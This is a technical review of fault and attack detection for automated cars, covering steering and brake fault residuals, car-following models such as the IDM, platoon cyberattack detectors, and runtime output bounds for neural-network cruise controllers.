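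The model relates the steering command to the yaw rate and, if a camera tracks the lane markings, to the car's position and heading in the lane. It can therefore reveal a steering offset, a steering system that turns the wheels less than commanded, or a faulty yaw-rate sensor. *Fault Detection and Isolation for Lateral Control of an Autonomous Vehicle* (Van der Ploeg, 2018) gives the parameters of a 2010 Toyota Prius. With those values, at 25 m/s, one degree of steering at the front wheels produces a steady yaw rate of 5.1° per second, and an uncorrected offset of 0.2° would move the car sideways by about 0.9 m in two seconds.

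A lane-keeping controller would correct most of that drift by steering the other way. The car would then run straight while the command stayed at −0.2°, and the residual measures this mismatch. However, a sideways slope of 2° also requires about 0.07° of steering to keep the car straight. Van der Ploeg therefore designed the filter so that road bank and curvature cancel out of the residual.

### California's automated highway

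The University of California's work began with a plan for automatically controlled cars to travel at high speed in close formation. In 1995, Douglas and colleagues described an early version of their monitoring system, which used four filters to detect faults in seven sensors and two actuators. They tested it in a detailed nonlinear simulation and called the results "very encouraging".

Noise and modelling errors blurred the fault patterns in the residuals. A fault also disturbed filters designed for other faults, which could then indicate the wrong component. The team trained a small neural network to recognise fault patterns across all the residuals. They also suggested ignoring any filter that indicated two faults at once, since simultaneous failures are unlikely.

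In *Testing and Evaluation of Robust Fault Detection and Identification* (2004), Chen, Ng and colleagues tested the system first in simulation, then on recorded data, and finally in real time on a Buick LeSabre at Crow's Landing, a test site in California. The real-time tests covered faults in the throttle, brake and steering actuators and in eight sensors, including those for wheel speed and yaw rate. In some tests the faults affected the car's control, and one series used a real actuator fault.

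This version replaced the neural network with a statistical test that computed the probability of each fault from the pattern of residuals. The report concludes that the system identified faults "as expected" despite road noise and modelling errors. This result is qualitative, but it is stronger evidence than the 1995 simulation because it comes from a moving car with the full set of disturbances.

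### An acceleration check with and without its process model

*Development of Vehicle Longitudinal Controller Fault Detection Algorithm based on Driving Data* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that is close to what the motorway car needs. The detector passes the demanded acceleration through a process model, a first-order lag with a delay, and compares the result with the measured acceleration. The researchers fitted this model to driving data from a Hyundai Ioniq.

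The comparison is useful only if the measured acceleration is right, so the program checks that first. It has three sources: the chassis accelerometer, another accelerometer in the GPS unit, and an estimate from the wheel-speed and yaw-rate sensors. It compares them in pairs, with limits at four standard deviations. At the reported noise levels, the limit for the two accelerometers is about 0.5 m/s², so the check would usually miss a smaller bias.

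The program that Yoon and colleagues tested reports a fault only if more than 60% of a residual's samples in one second exceed its limit. In a MATLAB simulation, they biased the chassis accelerometer at 16 s, and the program reported the fault at 17 s. When they introduced a fault in the acceleration controller at 14 s, the program reported it at 15 s. The one-second rule probably causes most of that delay, but it also prevented an alarm when noise briefly pushed a residual over its limit.

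Without the process model, the residual spiked whenever the demanded acceleration changed sharply, even when there was no fault. Yoon and colleagues warn that repeated spikes could cause false alarms. The process model removed most of this effect, and the alarm limit also widened during sharp changes. The researchers still list better handling of such changes as future work, along with tuning the parameters for a real car. The simulation shows why the model should include the lag, but two injected faults can't establish a false-alarm rate.

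### Steering faults on a Toyota Prius

Van der Ploeg's thesis tests the regression method described earlier, which separates a constant steering error from a proportional one, first in simulation and then on a car. In the simulation, which used motorway speeds and perfect sensors, road curvature and bank barely changed the residual, but a steering offset of 0.1° and a 10% loss of steering response were both clearly visible in it.

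The fault was harder to detect on the real Prius. Its camera data arrived 0.15 s late, its steering responded 0.1 s late, and its yaw-rate sensor's resolution was too coarse for the gentle movements of lane keeping. When the filter did not account for these effects, it did not detect a 20% loss of steering response. Once van der Ploeg had smoothed the measurements and added the delays to the model, the estimate settled at the correct value.

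The tests took place on a straight 100 m track at 30 to 40 km/h, with an injected offset of 0.2°, a 20% loss of response, or both. In the run with changing speed, the estimates of both faults took two to three seconds to settle, while a filter designed for a fixed 30 km/h never reached the right values. The method estimates the size of each fault, so a designer would still have to decide how large an estimate should trigger an alarm.

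Before anyone injected a fault, the filter estimated a steering offset of 0.34° in the supposedly healthy car. This is one of the more convincing results, because earlier tests by TNO, the Dutch research organisation that supplied the car, had found an offset of about 0.36°. Van der Ploeg compensated for the offset before continuing. A nominal model often has to describe a car that is already slightly out of adjustment.

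### Faults that nobody injected

*Fault Diagnosis of Self-Localization in Autonomous Vehicles Using a Model-Based Approach* (Kossen, 2019) uses recordings from the WEpods, small Dutch driverless shuttles. Their localisation system sometimes gave unreliable positions, and a steward on board had to notice this and stop the shuttle. Kossen found faults in the recordings by comparing the reported position with one predicted from the shuttle's motion.

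Kossen tried several ways of setting the limit, including one based on Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so this method doesn't need the Gaussian assumption, but its guarantee is much weaker. With the limit at five standard deviations, up to 4% of readings could still exceed it. On a recording chosen as fault-free, this method raised no alarms, while a limit on the residual's rate of change, set by trial and error, raised several. One fault-free recording is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, and Kossen had picked the faulty recordings because their problems were clear. Still, these were real faults that arose while the shuttles drove on a test track, rather than injected errors that imitate them.

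### Checking sensors across several cars

Another car could send by radio the second gap measurement that would reveal a constant error in the motorway car's radar range. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (Doostmohammadian and Rabiee, 2026) simulates this kind of sharing with four connected automated cars and four human-driven ones. Each connected car measures one human-driven car and shares its data with its neighbours, so every connected car can estimate the motion of all four human-driven cars. The observer that makes these estimates assumes only that the human-driven cars keep a nearly constant speed.

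At 15 s, one sensor's readings gained a random error averaging about four times the standard deviation of the normal noise. The sensor's residual rose above a limit with a nominal false-alarm probability of 5%, while the other cars' residuals stayed below it. Summing the squared residuals over 0.75 s put the faulty sensor above a stricter limit, with a nominal false-alarm probability of 0.3%.

These probabilities are calculated from the assumed noise, not from counting alarms. They are also high for a car that checks its sensors 20 times a second: 5% means about one false alarm a second, and 0.3% means more than 200 an hour, though many would come in clusters because the windows overlap. In a noisier simulation with a larger fault, the result from one version of the test exceeded only a limit with a nominal false-alarm probability of 32%.

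The method requires at least one trustworthy measurement of each human-driven car. In the four-car simulation, only one connected car observed each human-driven car, so there was no independent measurement to reveal a constant position error. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether the network would catch the motorway car's 5 m range bias.

### Healthy cars that look faulty

Many ordinary changes affect a car the same way a fault does. Suppose the motorway car weighs 1,625 kg, like the Prius, and carries an extra 200 kg. The same braking force then produces about 11% less deceleration, or 0.22 m/s² less when the command is −2 m/s². A 3% downhill slope reduces the deceleration by another 0.3 m/s². The typical error of the best model in Liu and colleagues' tests is also 0.3 m/s². If all three act in the same direction, they add up to about 0.8 m/s², the same as the weak brake.

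A low-level controller that regulates measured acceleration can partly hide the effects of a heavy load or a weak brake. It applies more brake pressure in both cases, which shrinks the acceleration residual. The detector would then have to compare brake pressure with deceleration, which requires the load as an input.

Tyre grip sets a harder limit. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.12, the tyres can slow the car by at most about 1.2 m/s², however well the brakes work. When the controller commands −2 m/s², the residual is the same as for the weak brake. A brake-fault alarm would misidentify the cause, but it would still be a valid warning that the car needs more room to stop.

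For steering, van der Ploeg calculated how large a fault the filter would wrongly report when the car differs from its model. The simulated car drove through motorway bends, with sideways accelerations of up to 3 m/s².

| Change in the car | Largest false steering fault |
|---|---|
| Front cornering stiffness 10% higher | 0.14° |
| 200 kg of extra load towards the rear | About 0.2° |
| Rotational inertia changed by 10% | About 0.001° |

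Tyre pressure, road friction and load affect cornering stiffness, so a 10% change is plausible in ordinary use. The errors in the first two rows are close to the 0.2° offset that van der Ploeg injected into the Prius. Small losses of steering response are even harder to find. In lane-keeping data from TNO, the main steering movement had an amplitude of only 0.13°, so a 10% loss would change it by about 0.013°.

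### Putting a learned controller in charge

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a simple formula calculated the command from the gap and the car's speed, and the Prius had a conventional lane-keeping controller. A neural network could replace either one without changing the model of the car. The tests are therefore evidence about detecting faults in the car, whichever controller issues the commands, but not about judging whether those commands are sensible.

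Changing the controller can still affect how well the detector works. Van der Ploeg's method needs the steering to vary, so a network that steers very smoothly would make an offset and a loss of response harder to tell apart. A network that changes its acceleration command abruptly would cause more of the spikes that Yoon and colleagues saw. A network that corners hard could take the tyres beyond the range in which force is proportional to slip angle.

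A network may also have learned to drive a car that responds differently from the real one. Suppose it trained in a simulator where the brakes act instantly and now controls a car with a 1.08 s lag. The leader brakes at 3 m/s², and the network immediately commands the same deceleration. The gap would stay at 37.5 m in the simulator, but on the road it shrinks by almost 13 m in five seconds. A detector with the correct lag in its model finds no fault, because the car responds as the model predicts.

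## Can a car-following model say what the vehicle should be doing?

The driving-behaviour residual needs a reference driver, which is usually a car-following model. Researchers have worked on such models since the 1950s, originally to describe how people drive in traffic. The general form is

a = f(v, d, vᵣ),

where v is the follower's speed, d the gap, vᵣ the relative speed and a the acceleration that the modelled driver would choose. The motorway car already measures all three inputs, so the check needs no extra sensor, but somebody has to choose the formula and the numbers that go into it.

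### Two formulas

The linear ACC law is a common description of adaptive cruise control:

a = k₁(d − t_h v) + k₂ vᵣ

Here t_h is the time gap the system tries to hold, so t_h v is the desired gap. The first term speeds the car up when the gap is too long and slows it when the gap is too short. The second term slows the car when it is closing in on the leader. Wang, Gunter and colleagues (2019) fitted this law to a 2019 SUV in *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units*. One of their fits gave k₁ = 0.0227 per second squared and k₂ = 0.194 per second. With those values, closing in at 1 m/s produces a deceleration of 0.19 m/s², about the same as a gap that is 8.5 m too short. The law responds so weakly to the gap that a 5 m error in the radar's range changes its output by only 0.11 m/s².

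The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, also covers driving on an open road:

a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d*/d)²]

d* = d₀ + t_h v − v vᵣ / (2√(a_max b))

On an empty road, the last term in the first equation vanishes. The car then accelerates from rest at a_max, and its acceleration falls to zero as it approaches the desired speed v₀. Behind another car, the last term compares the desired gap d* with the actual gap. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill gap d₀, the distance t_h v, and, when the car is closing in, an extra distance that depends on the comfortable deceleration b.

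Suppose a designer sets a_max to 1 m/s², v₀ to 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) and d₀ to 2 m for the motorway car, and sets t_h to 1.5 s because that is the time gap the car holds. In steady following the relative speed is zero, so

d* = 2 + 1.5 × 25 = 39.5 m

a = 1 − (25/33.3)⁴ − (39.5/37.5)² = 1 − 0.32 − 1.11 = −0.43 m/s².

The car is doing exactly what its designers intended, yet the formula calls for gentle braking. The reason is that t_h in the IDM is not the time gap that the car ends up holding. According to Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, the IDM settles at a gap of

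(d₀ + t_h v) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴),

which is 47.8 m here, or 1.9 s. With t_h = 1.2 s the desired gap d* falls to 32 m and the predicted acceleration to −0.05 m/s², close to the true value of zero.

An error of 0.3 s in this parameter therefore shifts the residual by 0.38 m/s². If the IDM's output replaced the command in the Kalman filter from the earlier calculations, the innovation would shift by 0.40 m/s, or nearly four standard deviations. With the alarm limit at five standard deviations, a healthy car would produce about 4,000 false alarms an hour.

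### Fitting a formula to a real car

Calibration means choosing the parameters so that the formula reproduces recorded driving. Wang and colleagues recorded 15 minutes of freeway driving in Nashville, with the SUV's adaptive cruise control on throughout and no other car cutting in. The SUV's radar measured the gap and relative speed. The differences between its readings and those from GPS units on both cars had a standard deviation of 0.7 m for the gap and 0.2 m/s for the relative speed.

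They compared three ways of finding k₁, k₂ and t_h. Batch optimization simulates the whole drive from the leader's recorded speed, then adjusts the parameters until the simulated gap is as close as possible to the measured one. Least squares looks only one step ahead. Over a step of length Δt, the linear law gives

new v = (1 − (k₁t_h + k₂)Δt) v + k₁Δt d + k₂Δt v_leader,

so the three coefficients on the right follow from ordinary linear regression, and the parameters follow from the coefficients. A particle filter runs hundreds of candidate parameter sets alongside the data and favours those that predict best, which allows it to work while the car drives.

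| Method | k₁ (1/s²) | k₂ (1/s) | t_h (s) | Average gap error | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch optimization | 0.0227 | 0.194 | 1.23 | 2.0 m | 0.24 m/s |
| Least squares | 0.0174 | 0.164 | 1.13 | 3.6 m | 0.26 m/s |
| Particle filter | 0.0353 | 0.224 | 1.26 | 2.4 m | 0.29 m/s |

Wang and colleagues consider all three fits good, although none reproduced an acceleration that began about 325 s into the drive. The fits also suggest that this SUV amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead, which can cause a traffic jam in a line of similar cars. A well-calibrated formula describes what a particular car does, including behavior its designers might not want.

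*Physics-Informed Koopman Learning for Data-Efficient System Identification of Automated Vehicle Dynamics* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and looks at several cars over much shorter periods. It fitted both formulas to 5, 7 or 11 seconds of driving and then predicted the next five seconds, using the leader's recorded speed. Its linear law has an extra parameter for the standstill gap. In 236 stretches of driving from OpenACC, a public collection of recordings of commercial ACC cars, the linear law's typical errors were 0.35 m/s in speed and 0.68 m in the gap. The IDM did almost as well, with 0.36 m/s and 0.70 m.

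Neural networks fitted to the same few seconds predicted speed less accurately, and the best of them had an error of 0.41 m/s. Li and colleagues also added a learned correction to each formula, which reduced the linear law's speed error by only 1% on the OpenACC data and increased the IDM's by about 8%. So for commercial ACC over a few seconds, a simple formula already predicts most of what any of these methods could.

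### Parameters that the data cannot settle

In the Nashville fits, the largest k₁ is twice the smallest, but the speed errors differ by only 0.05 m/s. This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the recorded motion determines the parameters uniquely.

Steady following is the worst case for estimating the parameters. If the gap equals t_h v and the relative speed is zero, both terms of the linear law are zero whatever the values of k₁ and k₂, so hours of such driving would determine only the time gap. Steady following constrains the IDM's parameters even less. A gap of 37.5 m at 25 m/s fits both v₀ = 33.3 m/s with t_h = 1.16 s and v₀ = 40 m/s with t_h = 1.30 s, and a_max and b do not affect the steady gap. If traffic speeds up to 30 m/s, however, the first parameter set gives a steady gap of 63 m and the second gives 50 m.

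Variation in the leader's speed usually helps. Wang and colleagues (2021) analysed four car-following models, including these two, and showed that with perfect measurements, parameter sets close to each other produce different motion for almost all starting conditions and parameter values. An exception occurs when k₂ equals 1/t_h and the car starts at its desired gap. The linear law then keeps the gap at exactly t_h v however the leader drives, so k₁ always multiplies zero and cannot be estimated from any recording. When the researchers allowed for moderate measurement errors, they found different parameter sets with nearly the same output for all four models.

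An undetermined parameter causes problems for a detector only in situations that the recordings did not cover. The table below applies the formulas to the earlier emergency, in which the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the network keeps the motorway car at 25 m/s. For the IDM, b is 1.5 m/s².

| Reference | Steady following | After 1 s of braking | After 2 s of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, t_h = 1.5 s | −0.43 m/s² | −3.1 m/s² | −9.5 m/s² |
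| IDM, t_h = 1.2 s | −0.05 m/s² | −2.3 m/s² | −8.1 m/s² |
| Linear law, batch optimization | +0.15 m/s² | −0.46 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² |
| Linear law, least squares | +0.16 m/s² | −0.36 m/s² | −0.9 m/s² |
| Linear law, particle filter | +0.21 m/s² | −0.51 m/s² | −1.3 m/s² |

The three fits to the SUV agree to within 0.06 m/s² in steady following but differ by 0.4 m/s² after two seconds of braking. The choice of formula matters far more than the choice of fit. After two seconds, the IDM produces a deceleration close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road, while the linear law produces a gentle one.

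A car that obeyed the batch-optimized law exactly would hit this leader after about six seconds, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, only a second later than a car that did not brake at all. The real SUV may well brake harder in an emergency, but the researchers fitted the law to ordinary freeway traffic, and its linear formula applies the same mild response to every situation. A model that describes normal ACC driving therefore does not necessarily describe safe driving.

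Unlike researchers who study a commercial ACC, developers of a learned controller can run the network in a simulator with a leader that brakes, accelerates and changes lanes as often as they like, instead of relying on the traffic they happen to meet. This makes the model's parameters easier to determine, but its formula may still fit the controller poorly.

### Detectors that use the IDM

A group led by Yiyang Wang at the University of Michigan built two detectors around the IDM to find sensor faults in a connected car that receives its leader's position and speed by radio. An extended Kalman filter uses the IDM to calculate how the follower should respond to the leader, predicts the follower's position and speed, and compares the predictions with the follower's sensor readings.

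If the leader's data arrive 0.5 s late, the filter uses the follower's speed from 0.5 s earlier and ignores any acceleration since then. If the follower is accelerating at 1 m/s², the speed used in the prediction is off by 0.5 m/s. The chi-squared test requires the innovations to average zero, and with this error they no longer do.

*Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2020) describes the group's first solution, which was to replace the test. An adaptive version of the filter estimates the noise levels from recent data. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the innovations that occur in fault-free driving. The boundary can have any shape and need not be centred on zero. The program chooses among four boundaries, applying a tight one while recent innovations are small and a loose one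 when they are large.

The second answer was to correct the prediction. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020), in *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation*, added the missing speed change to the state that the filter estimates and kept the chi-squared test. With a delay of 1.5 s, the correction reduced the average innovation in position from −0.44 to −0.10.

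Both studies used the same driving data, with the leader's speed taken from a real car in a Michigan field trial. The first study used 400 s of driving for training and 200 s for testing. The researchers simulated the follower with the IDM, setting t_h to 1 s, and added four kinds of fault to its position and speed readings: single spikes, bursts of noise, constant offsets and gradual drifts. No fault lasted longer than 20 readings, or two seconds. The fault size in their tables is a variance for the first three kinds and the largest possible value for a drift. A typical offset is therefore 1 m or 1 m/s at size 1, and about 0.3 m or 0.3 m/s at size 0.1.

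The results are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty reading a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Size 1, no delay | Size 0.1, no delay | Size 1, 1.5 s delay | Size 0.1, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: constant speed, chi-squared | 0.906 | 0.776 | 0.894 | 0.768 |
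| First study: IDM, chi-squared | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| First study: IDM, learned boundary | 0.981 | 0.947 | 0.978 | 0.929 |
| Second study: IDM, chi-squared | 0.984 | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.576 |
| Second study: IDM with delay correction, chi-squared | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.902 | 0.731 |

In the first study, most of the improvement came from the IDM. The learned boundary added at most 0.014 to the AUC in any test. In the second study, the uncorrected detector performed close to chance on small faults at the longest delay. This is not surprising, because the delay alone shifted the position innovation by 0.44, more than a typical small offset.

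Both studies combined IDM with a chi-squared test, but for small faults at the longest delay the AUC was 0.920 in one and 0.576 in the other. The second study let the delay vary at random and used a filter that does not adapt its noise levels, and either change could explain the difference. An AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a usable limit would produce, and a 200 s test is much too short to measure a rate of one false alarm in many hours.

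False alarms matter particularly here because the program replaces a suspicious reading with its own prediction. Wang and colleagues warn that if the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, the program could classify the reading as a sensor fault and discard it, and the following car would fail to react.

For the motorway car, the vehicle-response residual is a better check on the follower's own sensors than the car-following residual, because it uses the real command. The car-following residual uses the IDM's estimate of the command, so it also includes the errors in that estimate. The car-following model is useful when the command is unknown, as with another road user, or when the command itself needs checking.

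### A platoon with two driving modes

Designers who write the control law themselves do not have to estimate its parameters. *A Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Scheme For CAV Under Changing Driving Environment* (Ghosh, Saha and Roy, 2024) simulates a leader and 11 followers with cooperative adaptive cruise control, which uses radio messages between the cars. Roadside equipment signals which of two modes the followers should use. The time gap is 0.5 s on highways and 1.2 s in towns, and the gains also differ. At 25 m/s, switching from highway to town mode lengthens the desired gap by 17.5 m, which a detector with a single fixed law could easily flag as a fault.

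The detector therefore switches its own model along with the mode. It runs an observer for each follower, and when a residual crosses its limit, a second observer checks whether the false information came from the roadside equipment. The leader's motion came from recorded highway traffic and a standard urban driving cycle, and the researchers tested three attacks:

- An attacker recorded seven seconds of the second car's acceleration commands and sent them to the third car over and over. The detector noticed within 5 s.
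- The eighth car received the urban mode on a highway and fell so far behind that its cooperative control disengaged. The detector noticed within 2 s.
- In town, the attacker cut the radio link to three cars and sent one of them a false mode, which led to a likely rear-end collision. The detector noticed within 4 s.

In 720 further simulated runs with attacks of varying strength, the detector caught 93% of the attacks, on average within 11 s, and missed some of the weak ones. That is quick enough for a car that slowly falls behind, but too slow for the motorway emergency, where the car would have collided after five seconds.

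### When the same formula makes the data

*Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Lebaku, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good fit to simulated traffic can mean little. The team used the IDM to simulate ten cars on a single-lane road for 3,000 s. They then falsified the gap that one car perceives by making it ten times too large, adding random errors of up to 2, or shrinking it gradually. Two learned models, a random forest and a recurrent neural network, used the positions of all ten cars over 15 s to predict the next 5 s. The method would raise an alarm if the total prediction error exceeded the 95th percentile of its values in normal driving.

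The neural network explained 99.98% of the variation in position, but that percentage is high because the positions range over a 30 km road. Its average error was 82 units, presumably metres. The simulated cars soon settled at 10 m/s, so each covers only 50 m in five seconds, and assuming a constant speed would have been far more accurate. The random forest did better, with an average error of 5.7. The paper sets alarm limits for both models but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. By definition, 5% of normal predictions exceed a 95th-percentile limit, which at one prediction a second would mean 180 false alarms an hour.

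This study and both Michigan studies generated normal driving with the same formula, and the detector in the Michigan studies also used it. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the following vehicles obeyed the control law that the detector assumed. In such a simulation, the residual of a healthy car contains only the noise and delay that the researchers added. The results show that a detector can find faults in a car that obeys the formula, but not how often it would raise a false alarm because a healthy car deviated from it.

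Wang and colleagues note that a discrepancy between the model and a real vehicle may bring new difficulties. They simulated the follower because they lacked recordings of ACC cars with sensor faults. With the Michigan parameters, which include a 1 s time gap and a desired speed of 33.75 m/s, the IDM gives an acceleration of 0.18 m/s² when the motorway car is following steadily with a 37.5 m gap. In the simple Kalman filter, this discrepancy would shift the innovation by almost two standard deviations even without a fault. The comparison with a constant-speed model also favoured the IDM, because the simulated follower was an IDM driver.

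### How regular is real driving?

Li and colleagues used real driving for a related purpose, to tell whether adaptive cruise control (ACC) or a person was controlling a car as it followed another. They recorded 42 runs with two Lincoln MKZ cars on a main road in Wisconsin. ACC controlled the following car in 24 runs, at one of two distance settings, and one of two people drove it in the other 18.

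For each run, they fitted the linear law plus a learned correction to 15 s of data. They then compared the actual speed change in each of 30 overlapping one-second windows with the fitted model's prediction. The median variance of the residuals was 0.00225 (m/s²)² for ACC and 0.0254 (m/s²)² for the human drivers, about 11 times as large. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.05 and 0.16 m/s².

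A single limit on the variance correctly identified 21 of the 24 ACC runs and 15 of the 18 manual ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 85.4%. The researchers set the limit on other runs, but those runs had the same two drivers and ACC settings. Two people are too few to show how irregular human driving generally is.

The low ACC figure suggests that a real car can stay close to a formula, which is encouraging for a detector. However, the researchers fitted the model separately to each run and calculated the residuals from the same 15 s. With parameters fixed in advance, a detector would produce larger residuals. Refitting would also hide a consistent error. If a car always followed at a time gap of 0.6 s, the fitted t_h would be about 0.6 s and the residuals would vary very little.

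### What a learned controller changes

A neural network is not trained to obey the linear law or the IDM. If it learned by imitating people, it may also have picked up some of the irregularity that Li and colleagues measured in human drivers. A camera-to-command network can respond to things outside the formula's three inputs, such as brake lights two cars ahead or a signalling car in the next lane. Easing off early in those situations is good driving, but it produces a residual.

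Designers could fit the formula to the network's own driving. The residual would then measure how far the network has departed from its usual behaviour, which could reveal a corrupted computation. But any bad habit from training would be included in the baseline, such as the 0.6 s time gap. Alternatively, designers could choose parameters that represent the driving they want. At 25 m/s, a 0.6 s time gap is 15 m. At that distance, the IDM with t_h = 1.2 s gives a deceleration of 3.9 m/s², so the residual would be unmistakable. The batch-optimized linear law gives only 0.36 m/s², about the same as the shift that a 0.3 s error in the IDM's time gap causes in a healthy car.

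Large mistakes are easier to catch, even with an imperfect reference. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the command differs from the reference by more than 1 m/s², which leaves room for moderate errors in the parameters. When the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the network does nothing, the IDM with t_h = 1.2 s triggers the alarm after about half a second. The linear law takes 1.8 s. At that point the car could still avoid the collision by immediately braking at slightly more than 3.2 m/s², or 4.4 m/s² if the brakes took another second to respond. The linear law would therefore give a useful warning here, although a car controlled by it would have crashed.

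The limit of 1 m/s² does not help with the earlier example of a leader that slows down in an exit lane, because both formulas would still give a braking value. A program that selects the leader could exclude the exiting car, but if it used the same camera and made the same mistake as the network, the reference and the command could both be wrong.

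## Can the neural network controller be included in the model?

A car-following formula only approximates what a learned controller does. The controller's designers have an exact description because they know its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns inputs into a command. They can therefore use limits on the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed to compute the range of commands that the controller-output residual needs. A vehicle model can also use this range in place of the issued command to predict how the car should move if the network is working properly.

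If the monitor receives exactly the same inputs as the network, it can run a second copy of the network, and any difference between the two outputs means a computation was corrupted. It needs a range only when it works from different inputs, such as an observer's estimates.

For the motorway car, the range could be narrow. Suppose the errors in the three inputs never exceed 0.3 m or 0.3 m/s, three times their typical size. If the network responded like the gentle linear law fitted to the Nashville SUV, these errors could change its command by at most 0.07 m/s² in either direction. If it responded like the IDM with a time-gap setting of 1.2 s, they could change it by at most about 0.18 m/s². A flipped bit that changed the command from −1 m/s² to +0.5 m/s² would put it far outside either range.

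### Why simple bounds are too wide

Each neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The simplest way to bound the network's output is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron separately, layer by layer.

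Interval arithmetic can overestimate the output range of even a two-neuron network. Suppose both neurons receive the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's value between 0 and 1 separately, so it gives the difference a range of −1 to 1. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

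In a larger network, many neurons respond to the same inputs and their effects partly cancel, and the excess width of each layer's bounds carries over to the next. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) nevertheless uses bounds of this kind. It computes the upper and lower bounds with two auxiliary networks, which contain the original weights separated by sign. For the upper bound, positive weights multiply the highest inputs and negative weights multiply the lowest. The method is fast, never excludes a value the network could produce, and works with any activation function that never decreases.

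Lan and colleagues compute the exact range instead, by mixed-integer optimization, which searches over ordinary numbers and on/off switches together. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum s lies between l and h, according to interval arithmetic. Its output z and its switch σ, which is 0 or 1, must satisfy

z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ σh, z ≤ s − (1 − σ)l.

These conditions make z equal s when σ = 1 and 0 when σ = 0, which reproduces the ReLU. The solver first searches for the inputs and switch settings that give the lowest output, then for those that give the highest. In the two-neuron example, both neurons use the same x, so the lowest and highest outputs are both 0.

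The number of possible switch settings doubles with every neuron. The network in Lan and colleagues' simulation has 30 hidden neurons, so there are more than a billion combinations. A solver can rule out most of them, since a neuron whose sum cannot change sign needs no switch. The computations took 0.006 s per step on average, which is fast enough for the 0.1 s between steps, but a real car would need a guaranteed limit on the slowest step.

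Larger problems can take far longer. Xiang mentions that verifying some properties of ACAS Xu, a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, took more than 100 hours. Proving a property over a wide set of situations is harder, though, than bounding the output around one measurement.

### From a range of commands to a range of motions

Lan and colleagues build an interval observer around these bounds. The designer supplies the largest possible sensor error, the largest disturbance and an initial interval for every state. In the paper's simulation, the leader starts between 49 and 51 m along the road and the follower between 9 and 11 m. The gap between them is therefore at least 38 m (49 − 11) and at most 42 m (51 − 9). Widening these intervals by the sensor error gives the limits on the network's inputs, from which the optimization computes a range of commands.

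The vehicle model also contains a friction term proportional to the square of the speed. In general, the observer bounds such a curve with straight-line segments above and below it. For a car that only drives forwards, it is enough to square the two ends of the speed interval. If the speed is between 24 and 26 m/s, its square is between 576 and 676 m²/s².

The observer then moves both ends of every state interval forward by one step. For the motorway car's own speed, leaving out friction and lag, the two equations are

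upper(k+1) = (1 − ℓ) upper(k) + 0.1 u_max + ℓ(y + η_max) + w_max

lower(k+1) = (1 − ℓ) lower(k) + 0.1 u_min + ℓ(y − η_max) − w_max.

Here u_min and u_max are the ends of the command range, y is the measured speed, and ℓ is the gain. η_max is the largest sensor error, and w_max is the largest speed change per step that the model leaves out.

The bounds stay valid only if 1 − ℓ is not negative. At each step, the difference between the upper bound and the true speed is (1 − ℓ) times the previous difference, plus terms that are never negative. With ℓ = 1.5, an upper bound 1 m/s above the true speed could end up 0.5 m/s below it one step later. In the full model, no entry of the matrix A − LC may be negative. Lan and colleagues search for a gain that meets this condition and limits how much the uncertainties widen the interval.

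The first alarm rule reports a fault if the command lies outside the computed range, and the second does so if the next measurement lies outside its predicted interval. The prediction uses what the network could have commanded rather than what the car received, so a corrupted command can also show up in the car's motion. An ordinary observer that takes the issued command as its input would miss the corruption.

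A wider interval can reveal a fault that a narrower one misses. Suppose the command range is ±0.07 m/s², η_max is 0.3 m/s and w_max is 0.03 m/s. With ℓ = 0.5, the speed reading may differ from the middle of the interval by 0.67 m/s before the alarm sounds. Under a command of −2 m/s², the weak brake shifts this difference by only 0.16 m/s, so the observer never reports the fault. With ℓ = 0.05, the limit widens to 1.35 m/s, but the shift grows towards 1.6 m/s and triggers the alarm after about three seconds. The Kalman filter with a limit of five standard deviations took one second. The interval observer is slower because it allows for every error having its worst value at every step, but it raises no false alarms as long as the assumed limits hold.

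Lan and colleagues' proof also has a gap. It treats the width of the command range as an outside disturbance, but a wider state interval widens the command range, which widens the state interval again. The proof limits how much the observer amplifies a given disturbance, but this alone doesn't rule out runaway growth around the loop. No such growth appeared in their simulation.

### What the cruise-control simulation tested

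In that simulation, the network holds a set speed of 30 m/s when the road ahead allows it. Otherwise it keeps a distance of 10 m plus the distance covered in 1.4 s. Both cars start at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m. With no fault, the exact method gave much narrower ranges than interval arithmetic for the command and for the follower's speed and acceleration. The two methods did about equally well for the other states.

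Only the exact range revealed the fault in the command, a slow oscillation of up to 0.3 m/s² with a period of four seconds. The looser range was too wide to reveal it, even with the simulation's almost perfect measurements. With the motorway car's noisier sensors, the oscillation's peaks would still fall outside an exact range of ±0.07 or ±0.18 m/s².

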